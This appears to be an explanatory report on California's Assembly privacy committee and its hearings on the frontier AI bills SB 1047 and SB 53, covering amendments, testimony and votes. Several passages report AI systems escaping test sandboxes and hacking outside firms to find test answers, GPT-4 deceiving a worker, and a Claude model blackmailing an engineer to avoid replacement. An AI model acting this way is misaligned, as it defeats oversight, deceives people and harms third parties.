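# California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and the frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53

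## The committee, its chair and the path of a Senate bill

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is a standing committee of the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state's legislature. Its members review bills on technology, privacy and consumer protection before the whole Assembly votes on them. In 2024 and 2025 they heard two bills by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda, chaired the committee in both years and was still chair in late October 2026.

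### Frontier models, training compute and CalCompute

A foundation model is a large AI system that is trained on vast amounts of text, code, images and other data and can be used for many different tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time, and usually one of the most expensive to train. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that August, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among the leading developers. Committee staff wrote in their July 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that a frontier model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic."

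Both of Wiener's bills use training compute to determine which AI models they cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the threshold in both bills is 10^26 operations.

A modern AI chip performs something like 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need 10^11 seconds, more than 3,000 years, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips at full rate would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Real training runs fall well short of full rate, so they take longer or use more chips. Engineers also estimate training compute with a rule of thumb, operations ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). By this rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes just over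 10^26 operations.

The measure appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it counts what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, so as training methods improve, a model trained below the threshold can match an older one trained above it.

Both bills proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, because few universities can rent ten thousand chips for four months. SB 1047 would have started work on the cluster only if the Legislature set money aside for it. SB 53 gives the planning to a consortium inside the state's Government Operations Agency.

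### Jurisdiction, members and workload

AI is only part of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's work. Its *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* divides the committee's jurisdiction into 13 areas, including AI, drones, health privacy, charitable solicitation, and weights and measures. The committee also oversees the state's Department of Technology. In the same session that it took up SB 1047, it dealt with ticket resale, electric vehicle chargers, deepfake pornography and the right to repair.

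The committee had eleven members in 2024 and has had fifteen since 2025. Ten of the eleven returned in 2025, so most of the members who considered SB 53 already knew SB 1047. The vice chair has been a Republican each year: Joe Patterson in 2024, Diane Dixon in 2025 and Alexandra Macedo in 2026. The committee's *Agenda* (2026) for 16 June lists the other members as Isaac Bryan, Carl DeMaio, Josh Hoover, Jacqui Irwin, Josh Lowenthal, Tina McKinnor, Liz Ortega, Patterson, Gail Pellerin, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Chris Ward, Buffy Wicks and Lori Wilson. Several of them also write AI bills. Irwin, for instance, carried the 2024 law that requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data.

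In 2024 the committee received 96 bills and two resolutions. AI was the largest subject, with 22 bills and one resolution. The subject counts in the committee's summary add up to only 81 bills, which puts the AI share between 23 and 27 per cent. Members heard 80 bills and one resolution over ten hearings, and Newsom signed 41 of the bills. The committee's staff list has two consultants and a secretary.

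The following year was similar. The committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) lists 90 bills and one resolution, including 31 on privacy, 25 on consumer protection and 20 on AI. Members heard 83 bills in nine hearings, and 35 became law. The agendas give a partial picture of 2026. Bauer-Kahan opened the 21 April hearing with 24 bills to consider, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). CalMatters recorded 18 bills five days earlier.

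The AI bills on the committee's 2024 docket dealt mostly with deepfakes, watermarks, automated decisions, and chatbots on phone lines and in clinics. SB 1047 was the only one that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. The closest measure was AJR 6, a resolution from the same two-year session that urged the federal government to impose a six-month halt on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The resolution died in the committee.

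### How a Senate bill moves through

After the Senate passes a bill, the Assembly's Rules Committee refers it to a policy committee. That committee's consultants write the committee analysis, a public report released before the hearing that explains the bill, lists supporters and opponents, and sets out any amendments the committee wants. Staff and the bill's author negotiate over those amendments beforehand, so much of the committee's effect on the text comes before anyone testifies.

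The hearing of 1 April 2025 on AB 1405 shows how the committee usually hears a bill, although this one began in the Assembly. It was Bauer-Kahan's own bill, so Dixon chaired in her place. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Bauer-Kahan starts by accepting the committee amendments. Each side may then bring two witnesses for two minutes each, and a lone witness may use all four minutes. Everyone else in the room may give only a name, an organization and a position. Longer arguments go in writing through the committee's website.

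Each side has four minutes to testify, which is short for a bill on a subject such as the chance that an AI model helps someone build a weapon. Most of the substantive debate comes afterwards, when members question the author and the witnesses. The exchange over AB 1405 ran several times as long as the testimony. Bauer-Kahan said that hearings often raise points the author has not heard before, and she left with several to work on.

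A member then moves the bill, another seconds, the author makes a closing appeal, and the secretary calls the roll. A bill needs yes votes from eight of the fifteen members, a majority of the full membership, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Members often miss votes because they sit on several committees and present their own bills elsewhere. The chair therefore holds the roll open so latecomers can vote before the hearing ends. AB 1405 had five yes votes and one no, three short of passing, when Dixon left its roll open.

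The committee can hear presentations without a quorum but must wait for more members before it votes. Bauer-Kahan began the 23 June 2026 hearing this way, "as a subcommittee", according to CalMatters. The committee also puts uncontroversial bills on a consent calendar and passes them together in one vote, as it did with eight of the 24 bills on 21 April 2026.

The Rules Committee sends some bills to two policy committees, a process called double referral, and each committee reviews the parts in its own field. The liability and whistleblower clauses of the frontier bills went to the Assembly Judiciary Committee because it handles civil liability and the rules for lawsuits. These clauses determine who can sue a developer, for what, and how the law protects an employee who reports a danger. Bauer-Kahan also sits on Judiciary, so she had a vote in both committees. The Senate also uses double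 referrals. When AB 1405 reached the Senate, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405*, noted that the bill would go next to the Senate Governmental Organization Committee.

A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and after that to the Assembly floor. If the Assembly changes a Senate bill, the Senate must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor. A bill that is heavily amended on the floor can return to the policy committee, as SB 53 did in September 2025 under Assembly Rule 77.2.

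### Bauer-Kahan's own AI bills

Bauer-Kahan was a regulatory lawyer before she entered the Assembly, and her longest campaign there concerns automated decisions, in which software scores or ranks people for a job, a home or medical care. Her 2024 bill, AB 2930, would have set transparency, accountability and fairness rules for systems that play a substantial part in such decisions. It followed an earlier attempt, AB 331, and died in the Senate. Its 2025 successor, AB 1018, would have required developers and users of these systems to disclose more about them. At the end of 2025 it was on the Senate's inactive file, where a bill stays until someone calls it up for a vote. Any bill still there when the session closed on 31 August 2026 lapsed.

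AB 1405 fared better. It sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their conduct, but does not itself require any audits. Bauer-Kahan presented it in April 2025 as groundwork, so that a later law requiring audits could rely on auditors who were expert, independent and known to the state. Her witness, Shea Brown of the auditing firm Babel AI, said New York City had caused trouble for auditors and companies by requiring bias audits without defining an auditor.

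The objections came from Republicans. Patterson asked why government should keep the list when a trade association could. DeMaio agreed that California would eventually need auditors but found no test in the bill for who qualified. CalMatters quoted him as saying, "There's no standard, but there's a club that we're creating." He wanted the State Auditor to draw up criteria first and bring them back to the committee. Bauer-Kahan answered that industry practice had become clearer over the past year and that a bill on a fast-moving technology has to leave some room. She also said she was surprised to hear Republicans ask for a more prescriptive text. DeMaio had a point, though, because a registry of auditors is only about as useful as its entry requirements, and in April 2025 those were thin.

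Newsom had signed AB 1405 and SB 813 by 11 September 2026. The committee had heard SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, that July. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the pair as a registry for auditors and a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems and models. The governor's office called the laws the nation's first standards for independent third-party AI audits, as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with an independent verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

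Her other AI bills have had mixed results. AB 2885 wrote a single definition of artificial intelligence into several of California's legal codes in 2024. In 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept some companion chatbots away from minors.

### Her statements on frontier risk

These bills concern harm that AI does now to applicants, tenants and children. Before the summer of 2026, Bauer-Kahan said little on the public record about frontier or catastrophic risk outside the three hearings. She made two notable statements later that year, both after a run of incidents at the AI companies.

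In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two advanced models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the barrier between their test environment and the internet, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. The committee's background paper cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside organizations' systems.

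On 10 August the committee held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity with a select committee that Irwin chairs. Bauer-Kahan told it that California had to protect its infrastructure from "both nefarious actors but also rogue models", according to CalMatters, and she referred to the summer's losses of control at OpenAI and elsewhere. Her example was a cyberattack that weekend that had forced a California city to shut down its systems, including 911. She did not attribute the attack to an AI model. She also promised to take over Irwin's cybersecurity work once Irwin left for Congress.

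She went further on 27 October, at an Assembly oversight hearing on the results of SB 53, where lawmakers questioned company executives about agents that had slipped out of control. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, quotes her as calling it unacceptable to release such frontier models "into the wild" and deal with the results afterwards. In April she had made a similar demand about companion chatbots, saying they should be "safe by design", according to CalMatters. At the October hearing she also promised that her caucus would bring a comprehensive package of bills as soon as the Legislature returned.

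## SB 1047: the hearing of 18 June 2024

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024 and sent it to the Assembly. Most state AI bills that year regulated uses of AI, but SB 1047 placed duties on the companies that build the largest models, regardless of what their customers do with them. MultiState, in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, called it the clearest example of this approach among some 600 state bills.

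### The bill as it reached the committee

The 5 June version of the bill (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. No known model met both conditions. Committee staff estimated in their analysis (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024) that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of that compute.

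Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. After training, it had to test the model and, before release, put safeguards in place. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The certificates and reports went to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology.

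The bill's requirements were meant to prevent what it called critical harms: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model committing crimes on its own, and other harms of comparable gravity.

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill. A court could have fined a developer up to 10 per cent of the model's compute cost for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model just above the cost threshold, the maximum fines would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

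### What the committee changed

Staff printed the whole bill in the analysis, with their changes marked. Wiener accepted the changes at the start of the hearing, and the Assembly wrote them into the bill on 20 June.

The largest change was the removal of the "limited duty exemption". Under the 5 June text, a developer could decide before training that a planned model would have no "hazardous capability", meaning it could not help anyone cause one of the listed harms. The model had to be no more capable than one that was plainly harmless or already exempt. A developer that certified this under penalty of perjury was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. If it had made an honest mistake, it could report the error within 30 days of finishing training and switch the model off until it complied.

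The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because a developer has to train a model before testing it, yet had to judge the model before training it. The complaint was only half right, since the 5 June text also let a developer train under the full set of duties, test the finished model and then claim the exemption. Staff agreed that the early judgment was confusing, but they responded by removing the exemption. They reasoned that the whole bill assumes models above a certain size are risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them.

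The next two changes loosened the bill's requirements. The 5 June text required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included documents from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, a federal agency), as well as industry best practice. The committee's version required them only to consider such guidance. It also replaced a ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk with a requirement to take reasonable measures against the risk.

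The shutdown requirement had worried open-source developers most, because they cannot recall copies of the models they publish. The old definition of shutdown covered all copies in the developer's custody or control, with an exception for certain licences that CalChamber found hard to interpret. The new one covered training, the model and any derivatives the developer controls. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the requirement did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. Staff added that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its hardware rather than the model.

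The committee also gave the Frontier Model Division power to reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. Committee staff argued that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day prove dangerous, or that 10^26 models might be harmless once far larger ones existed. But the Division could not change the $100 million minimum, which limited its power considerably. The two thresholds coincide when computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. A 10^25 model then costs $10 million, so the Division could not have covered it even if it was dangerous. If prices halved, a 10^26 model would cost $50 million and would not be covered either. Staff acknowledged that the Legislature might then have to change the minimum.

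The Division could also reset the threshold for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result. Below that, the original developer stayed responsible, even if someone else had added nearly a third of the original compute. Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after that much fine-tuning by others. They cited leaked figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's advice that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, begin to change a model's behavior. By these figures, fine-tuning can begin to change a model's behavior with one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used.

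Several amendments made the bill stricter:

- From 2028, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited third-party auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The old text had made accreditation optional.
- The old text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Staff consulted a dictionary, decided that this might only require a company to try its best, and wrote a plain prohibition.
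- A developer could no longer escape its duties by copying a model to other hardware and calling the copy a derivative.

The old text also excluded any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. Staff pointed out that this might exclude a robot's stabbing spree, since its maker could have used a knife instead. Their replacement excluded only harms from information that was already public, though they called the new wording imperfect.

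The committee created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the stronger Division, and moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency. Wiener promised to keep working on enforcement and whistleblowers with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which would hear the bill next.

### The testimony

Wiener told the committee that the bill would require large AI companies to do what they had already promised. Several had pledged in Seoul a few weeks earlier to test their models for severe risks. He wanted a law because nobody knew who would run those companies in five years, or what pressure they would face to make a profit. Ari Kagan, a startup founder who spoke for Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, added that voluntary promises put the companies that keep them at a disadvantage, because careful firms fall behind their competitors. Sneha Revanur,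 the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, a youth group that also sponsored the bill, said the public had no say in risks that it would have to bear.

The first opponent ran a San Diego weather-forecasting company. He conceded that the bill did not cover his model, but he could imagine spending $100 million on training one day. He also feared that limits on large models would hurt the small firms that build on them. He called AI "linear algebra" and wanted the state to punish harmful uses of AI. He said that an arsonist could use a forecast that helps prevent wildfires to find the driest day, and that he would be liable.

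That example was weak. A dry-weather forecast is usually public, and the committee had just excluded harms caused by public information. The fire would also have to cause harm comparable to that of a mass-casualty weapon or a $500 million cyberattack. His worry about downstream firms was sounder, because a court order against one large model could affect every product built on it.

Ronak Daylami of CalChamber said she was still reading the amendments. She acknowledged that they made the bill's structure more straightforward, but said they did little to address her main objections, which were that the thresholds were arbitrary, that the Division could now change them, and that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. She argued that this liability would discourage both open and closed models. She also objected that a developer might have to shut down harmless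 products along with a dangerous one, because the shutdown clause had no limit based on risk.

Wiener made his most detailed argument of the day about liability. He said anyone could already sue a developer under tort law, the body of law on compensation for harm, if someone else misused its model, though he granted that courts had yet to settle how such cases would go. Those suits don't require a minimum amount of damage or the Attorney General's involvement. Under his bill, he said, only the Attorney General could sue, and only after a catastrophe that followed a failure to do the safety evaluation. He had rejected proposals for strict liability (liability even for a developer that acted reasonably), a private right to sue and a state license.

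Patterson asked whether the bill stopped the other lawsuits, and Wiener said it did not. A developer would therefore face the bill's liability, which was narrower than tort law, in addition to tort liability. Wiener also made the bill sound more lenient towards developers than it was. Under the 5 June version, the Attorney General could seek a shutdown order or the deletion of a model only after harm or an imminent threat, but could seek fines without either. A safety evaluation did not protect a developer that released a model despite an unreasonable risk.

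### What safety testing costs

Irwin asked what the tests involved. Wiener called up Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that researches how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR took no position on the bill. Painter estimated that such testing takes "single-digit weeks" and costs from hundreds of thousands of dollars to single-digit millions, according to CalMatters' transcript.

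| Cost of testing | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.1% |
| $1 million | 1% |
| $9 million | 9% |

The share is smaller for more expensive models, since $9 million of testing would be 0.9 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Painter's figures support Wiener's claim that the evaluations were affordable, but they covered only 2024 models and only tests for early evidence that a dangerous capability was absent. They excluded the costs of outside audits, lawyers and fixing a model that failed. A delay of several weeks can also matter more to a company racing its competitors than the cost of the tests.

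### Questions about waiting, expertise and time

Irwin also asked what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were better known. Wiener pointed to data privacy and social media, where lawmakers had waited until the damage was done. Those examples are evidence that regulating late can allow harm, but not that lawmakers in 2024 knew enough about AI to regulate it early. Wiener expected nothing from Congress, where the House majority leader had said a week earlier that he saw no significant AI bill advancing, but he would accept a reasonable federal law that overrode California's.

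Irwin also questioned whether the Frontier Model Division could hire enough technical experts. She had worked on cybersecurity for years and knew the state struggled to hire them, yet the Division was to write standards, review certificates, publish incident reports and advise the governor. Wiener replied that the state would have to pay competitive salaries, and that the Division's job had become easier because developers now only had to consider its guidance. Irwin suggested giving the Division fewer tasks or relying on NIST's standards.

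Hoover asked the opponents what a better balance would look like. The weather forecaster recommended relying on existing laws against fraud, impersonation and cybercrime. Neither opponent offered a rule for the catastrophic cases the bill was about.

Patterson complained that there had been too little time to review the amendments. The day before, he had seen people outside his office trying to make sense of them. Nobody except Wiener had described the bill to him as "light touch", and he wanted to hear from the companies it would affect. His complaint about time was fair. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a legislative tracking page, dates the analysis 17 June, so members and witnesses had about a day to read a 36-page document with amendments that rewrote much of the bill. But Patterson also praised the analysis, said he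 thought something needed to happen, and did not commit to opposing the bill.

### Bauer-Kahan's case for the bill

Bauer-Kahan spoke last. She began with Patterson's point, apologizing for the schedule and saying her staff had been sending emails long into the night. She then explained why she supported the bill.

Drawing on her experience as a regulatory lawyer, she said that a law has to be clear enough for people to follow, and she hoped that even the bill's opponents would now find this one understandable. Nobody had told her they disputed the definition of critical harm, and she thought everyone in the room wanted to prevent mass casualties and $500 million disasters. The law usually punishes harm after it happens, she said, but the state should use its chance to prevent harms this large. She added that risk assessments were a familiar way to do this, since many of CalChamber's members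 already carried them out.

The argument is weakest where it moves from agreement about the harms to agreement about prevention. The opponents accepted that the listed outcomes were terrible but objected to making developers answer in advance for what other people might do. Bauer-Kahan partly acknowledged this when she said that the weather forecaster favored punishment, "maybe not on the front end". Her point about existing practice also omits that a company that assesses risk voluntarily can choose its own standard and faces no fine for falling short of it.

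She said open models carry serious risks but are also important to competition. She thought the new shutdown definition dealt with open-source developers' main complaint, because they would have to test a model before releasing it but would not have to control it afterwards. She expected CalCompute to help competition too. She stopped short of Wiener's description of the bill as "light touch", but called it reasonable.

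### The comparison with the EU AI Act

Bauer-Kahan then asked why companies objected to SB 1047 when, as she read it, the European Union's AI Act would require much more of them. She said "everyone believes it's going to require licensing" for models this risky. Daylami replied that she had not had time to compare the texts since the amendments, but had heard that California's bill went further in some respects.

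Each of them was partly right. The EU Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and it sets no minimum training cost. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training data, which SB 1047 did not. But the amended SB 1047 required developers to build a shutdown capability before training and to get an outside auditor's certificate before release, and the EU Act requires neither.

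The remark about licensing was wrong. Under the EU Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, but it does not need the Commission's permission to release the model. SB 1047 did not require permission for release either.

### The vote and the final bill

The bill had five votes when Bauer-Kahan left the roll open, one short of the six it needed in the eleven-member committee. The final vote was 8 to 0. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) records all eight Democrats voting yes and the three Republicans, Patterson, Dixon and Hoover, not voting. The three Republicans voted on other bills that day and opposed one of them, SB 1272, so they seem to have deliberately chosen not to vote on SB 1047.

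The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill 9–1 on 2 July, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it 11–3 on 15 August with another large set of amendments. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the bill's third sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described these amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. They abolished the Frontier Model Division, which went further than Irwin had suggested, and moved its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. They limited fines against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, which brought the text closer to what Wiener had told the committee in June. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the usual standard in tort law.

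Most of the committee's changes survived in the version both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill still had no limited duty exemption, developers still only had to consider guidance, and the shutdown duty covered only models and derivatives the developer controlled. The power to reset the compute threshold moved to the Government Operations Agency, but the Board of Frontier Models, which now had nine members, had to approve the agency's regulations. Audits became annual and were to begin in 2026, two years earlier than the committee had proposed, but developers no longer needed a certificate before releasing a model. The outright ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk also remained.

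The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August. Irwin and Ortega, who had voted for it in committee, did not vote for it on the floor. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and rejected the view that the state had no role. He objected first to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He argued that any framework had to rest on evidence and keep pace with the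 technology.

Newsom's objection about large systems echoed CalChamber, which wanted the state to regulate risky uses. His objection about small models suggested a broader law than the one most opponents had fought. The committee had tried to keep the bill up to date by making the compute threshold adjustable, but the fixed $100 million minimum would still have excluded the inexpensive, specialized models that worried him. His argument is weaker as a reason for having no law at all, since a rule for the largest models does not prevent a later rule for small ones. On the day of the veto, he announced that he had enlisted leading AI experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

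## SB 53: the rewritten bill and the hearing of 16 July 2025

In the spring of 2025 SB 53 contained only two parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and CalCompute (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). The Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, and the California Chamber of Commerce took no position. Wiener was waiting for a report from the experts Newsom had enlisted after vetoing SB 1047. It came out on 17 June, and on 8 July Wiener added many of its recommendations to SB 53, which turned it into a transparency bill. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee heard it on 16 July. According to Open States' *Vote on SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Judiciary Committee had already approved the bill 12–0 on 1 July, which was before the transparency rules were added.

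### The working group's report

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the governor's working group. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), offered principles for lawmakers under the motto "trust but verify" and did not endorse or oppose any bill.

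The report starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Lawmakers who act early on limited evidence may write useless rules, but if they wait for better evidence, AI capabilities may jump suddenly and leave them too late. Bommasani and colleagues recommended laws that produce evidence, such as disclosure rules and incident reports. They also argued that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode.

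The report's main historical examples were tobacco and oil. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming accurately while the company told the public the science was uncertain. The report did not accuse AI companies of the same conduct, but it showed how little they disclosed. An index of 14 major developers gave them average scores of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risk and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on the world.

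*Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, by committee staff member Bennett (2025), relies heavily on this report and presents the bill as an attempt to put the report into law. The bill's system for reporting incidents closely copies the report's. It requires developers to report incidents and allows members of the public to do so.

The fit is looser on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Bommasani and colleagues wanted lawmakers to focus on it. Bennett argued that the bill did so by covering only four dangerous capabilities:

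- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out or assisting a cyberattack
- committing serious crimes with little human involvement
- evading the control of the developer or user.

He wrote that each of these used to require expert knowledge. That is plausible for designing a new pathogen but much less so for theft, and people already use ordinary software in cyberattacks. CalChamber made this complaint in its letter and was right about the wording. In practice, the bill excluded ordinary crime mainly through its high damage thresholds.

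### The bill of 8 July

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new version a "light-touch approach". The bill applied to any developer that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer had to write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol explaining how it tested for catastrophic risks, reduced them, protected its model weights and responded to emergencies. It also had to publish its assessments of the risks from using models inside the company, and a transparency report with each new model. It could black out trade secrets and security details if it explained why.

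The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident or course of conduct. It gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Attorney General, such as the theft of model weights, a loss of control that hurt someone, or a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around monitoring. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not prohibit developers from releasing a dangerous model.

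### The evidence of danger, as of July 2025

Some of the best evidence in the analysis came from the developers. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues added that Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Companies have little commercial reason to exaggerate such warnings, although the warnings also make their products look powerful.

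Bennett's other examples were more mixed. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and methods for making them within an hour. This showed what a chatbot would tell a novice, but not whether the novice could make the pathogens. In 2022, researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery system to seek out toxic molecules, and it produced 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. That is alarming, but the system was a specialized tool rather than a frontier model, so it is better evidence for the opponents' view that small models can be dangerous than for a bill about large ones.

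On loss of control, Bennett cited a case in which GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to help it with a test designed to block bots, and told the worker it had poor eyesight. He also cited an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers told a Claude 4 model that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and the model resorted to blackmail. This was a year before the break-ins at outside companies, and Bennett acknowledged that his examples came from research settings and that experts disagreed about how much they proved.

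### What the committee changed

**Capability thresholds.** Under the 8 July text, developers had to describe their tests and safeguards. The committee added a requirement to state the thresholds at which they would consider a model dangerous and what they would do when a model reached one. Developers had to state in each transparency report whether the model had crossed a threshold. Bennett's reason was that leading developers already used thresholds and that outside experts could check a company's results against them. The first time a model crossed a threshold, the developer also had to tell the Attorney General. Because developers set their own thresholds, this duty gave them some incentive to set them high.

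To count as a large developer, a company now also needed more than $100 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Bennett took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month, and said the threshold would spare smaller startups.

The 8 July text would have covered a developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $80 million last year, because only compute counted. The amended text would exempt that developer from the protocol, the transparency reports and the duty to report incidents, however dangerous its model was. If its revenue rose to $120 million this year, the amended bill would cover it next year. Money from investors is not revenue, so a developer could raise $1 billion, spend much of it on training and remain exempt.

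Bennett justified the change by quoting the working group's doubts about compute as a measure. But Bommasani and colleagues had suggested using compute as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. A revenue test only removes developers from that list, without any closer examination of their models.

A less noticed amendment had the opposite effect by counting later training towards the threshold. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune would exceed it, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

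The analysis also once misdescribes the threshold as access to 10^26 operations "per second" rather than in total. A computer that fast would reach the threshold in one second and need about 100 billion modern AI chips.

The rewritten SB 53 required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they own and control. SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability, but under SB 53 a developer could comply by disclosing that it lacked it. As in SB 1047, the clause did not cover copies of open models that others had downloaded.

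If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer had to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Bennett doubted that the Attorney General's office was the right place to report that a model had just helped someone make a bioweapon, and 15 days was too long to wait. The developer still had to report the incident to the Attorney General within 15 days.

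From 2027, the Attorney General would produce an annual report on incidents, whistleblower complaints and audits, without naming the companies. Bennett argued that without this report, only the Attorney General would see the incident reports, and other decision-makers could miss serious risks. The amendments also exempted the individual reports from California's public records law.

From 2030, each large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to tell. The auditor would send a short summary to the Attorney General. Bennett compared a system without audits to letting students grade their own exams. He chose 2030 because there were few qualified auditors, a problem that Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 was also meant to address.

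The working group's report only partly supports this audit requirement. Its case for outside assessment rests largely on thousands of independent researchers who have no contract with the developer. It treats hired evaluators as a separate and less independent group, and the auditors required by the committee would be hired. These auditors also would not have to judge whether a protocol was good, so a developer with a weak but clear protocol could pass every year.

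**Penalties.** The 8 July text left the amounts blank. The committee filled them in:

| Violation by a developer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000 |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 |
| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million the first time, $10 million after that |

A developer that fixed a first violation in the lowest tier within 30 days would pay nothing. Publishing a late document counted as fixing the violation. An auditor that broke the rules could owe up to $10,000. The top penalty for a first offence equalled 1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the bill covered, and a far smaller share of the revenue of a company such as Google.

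The committee also lowered the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50. The analysis gives no reason for this, and its summary still uses the old number.

### The comparison with New York

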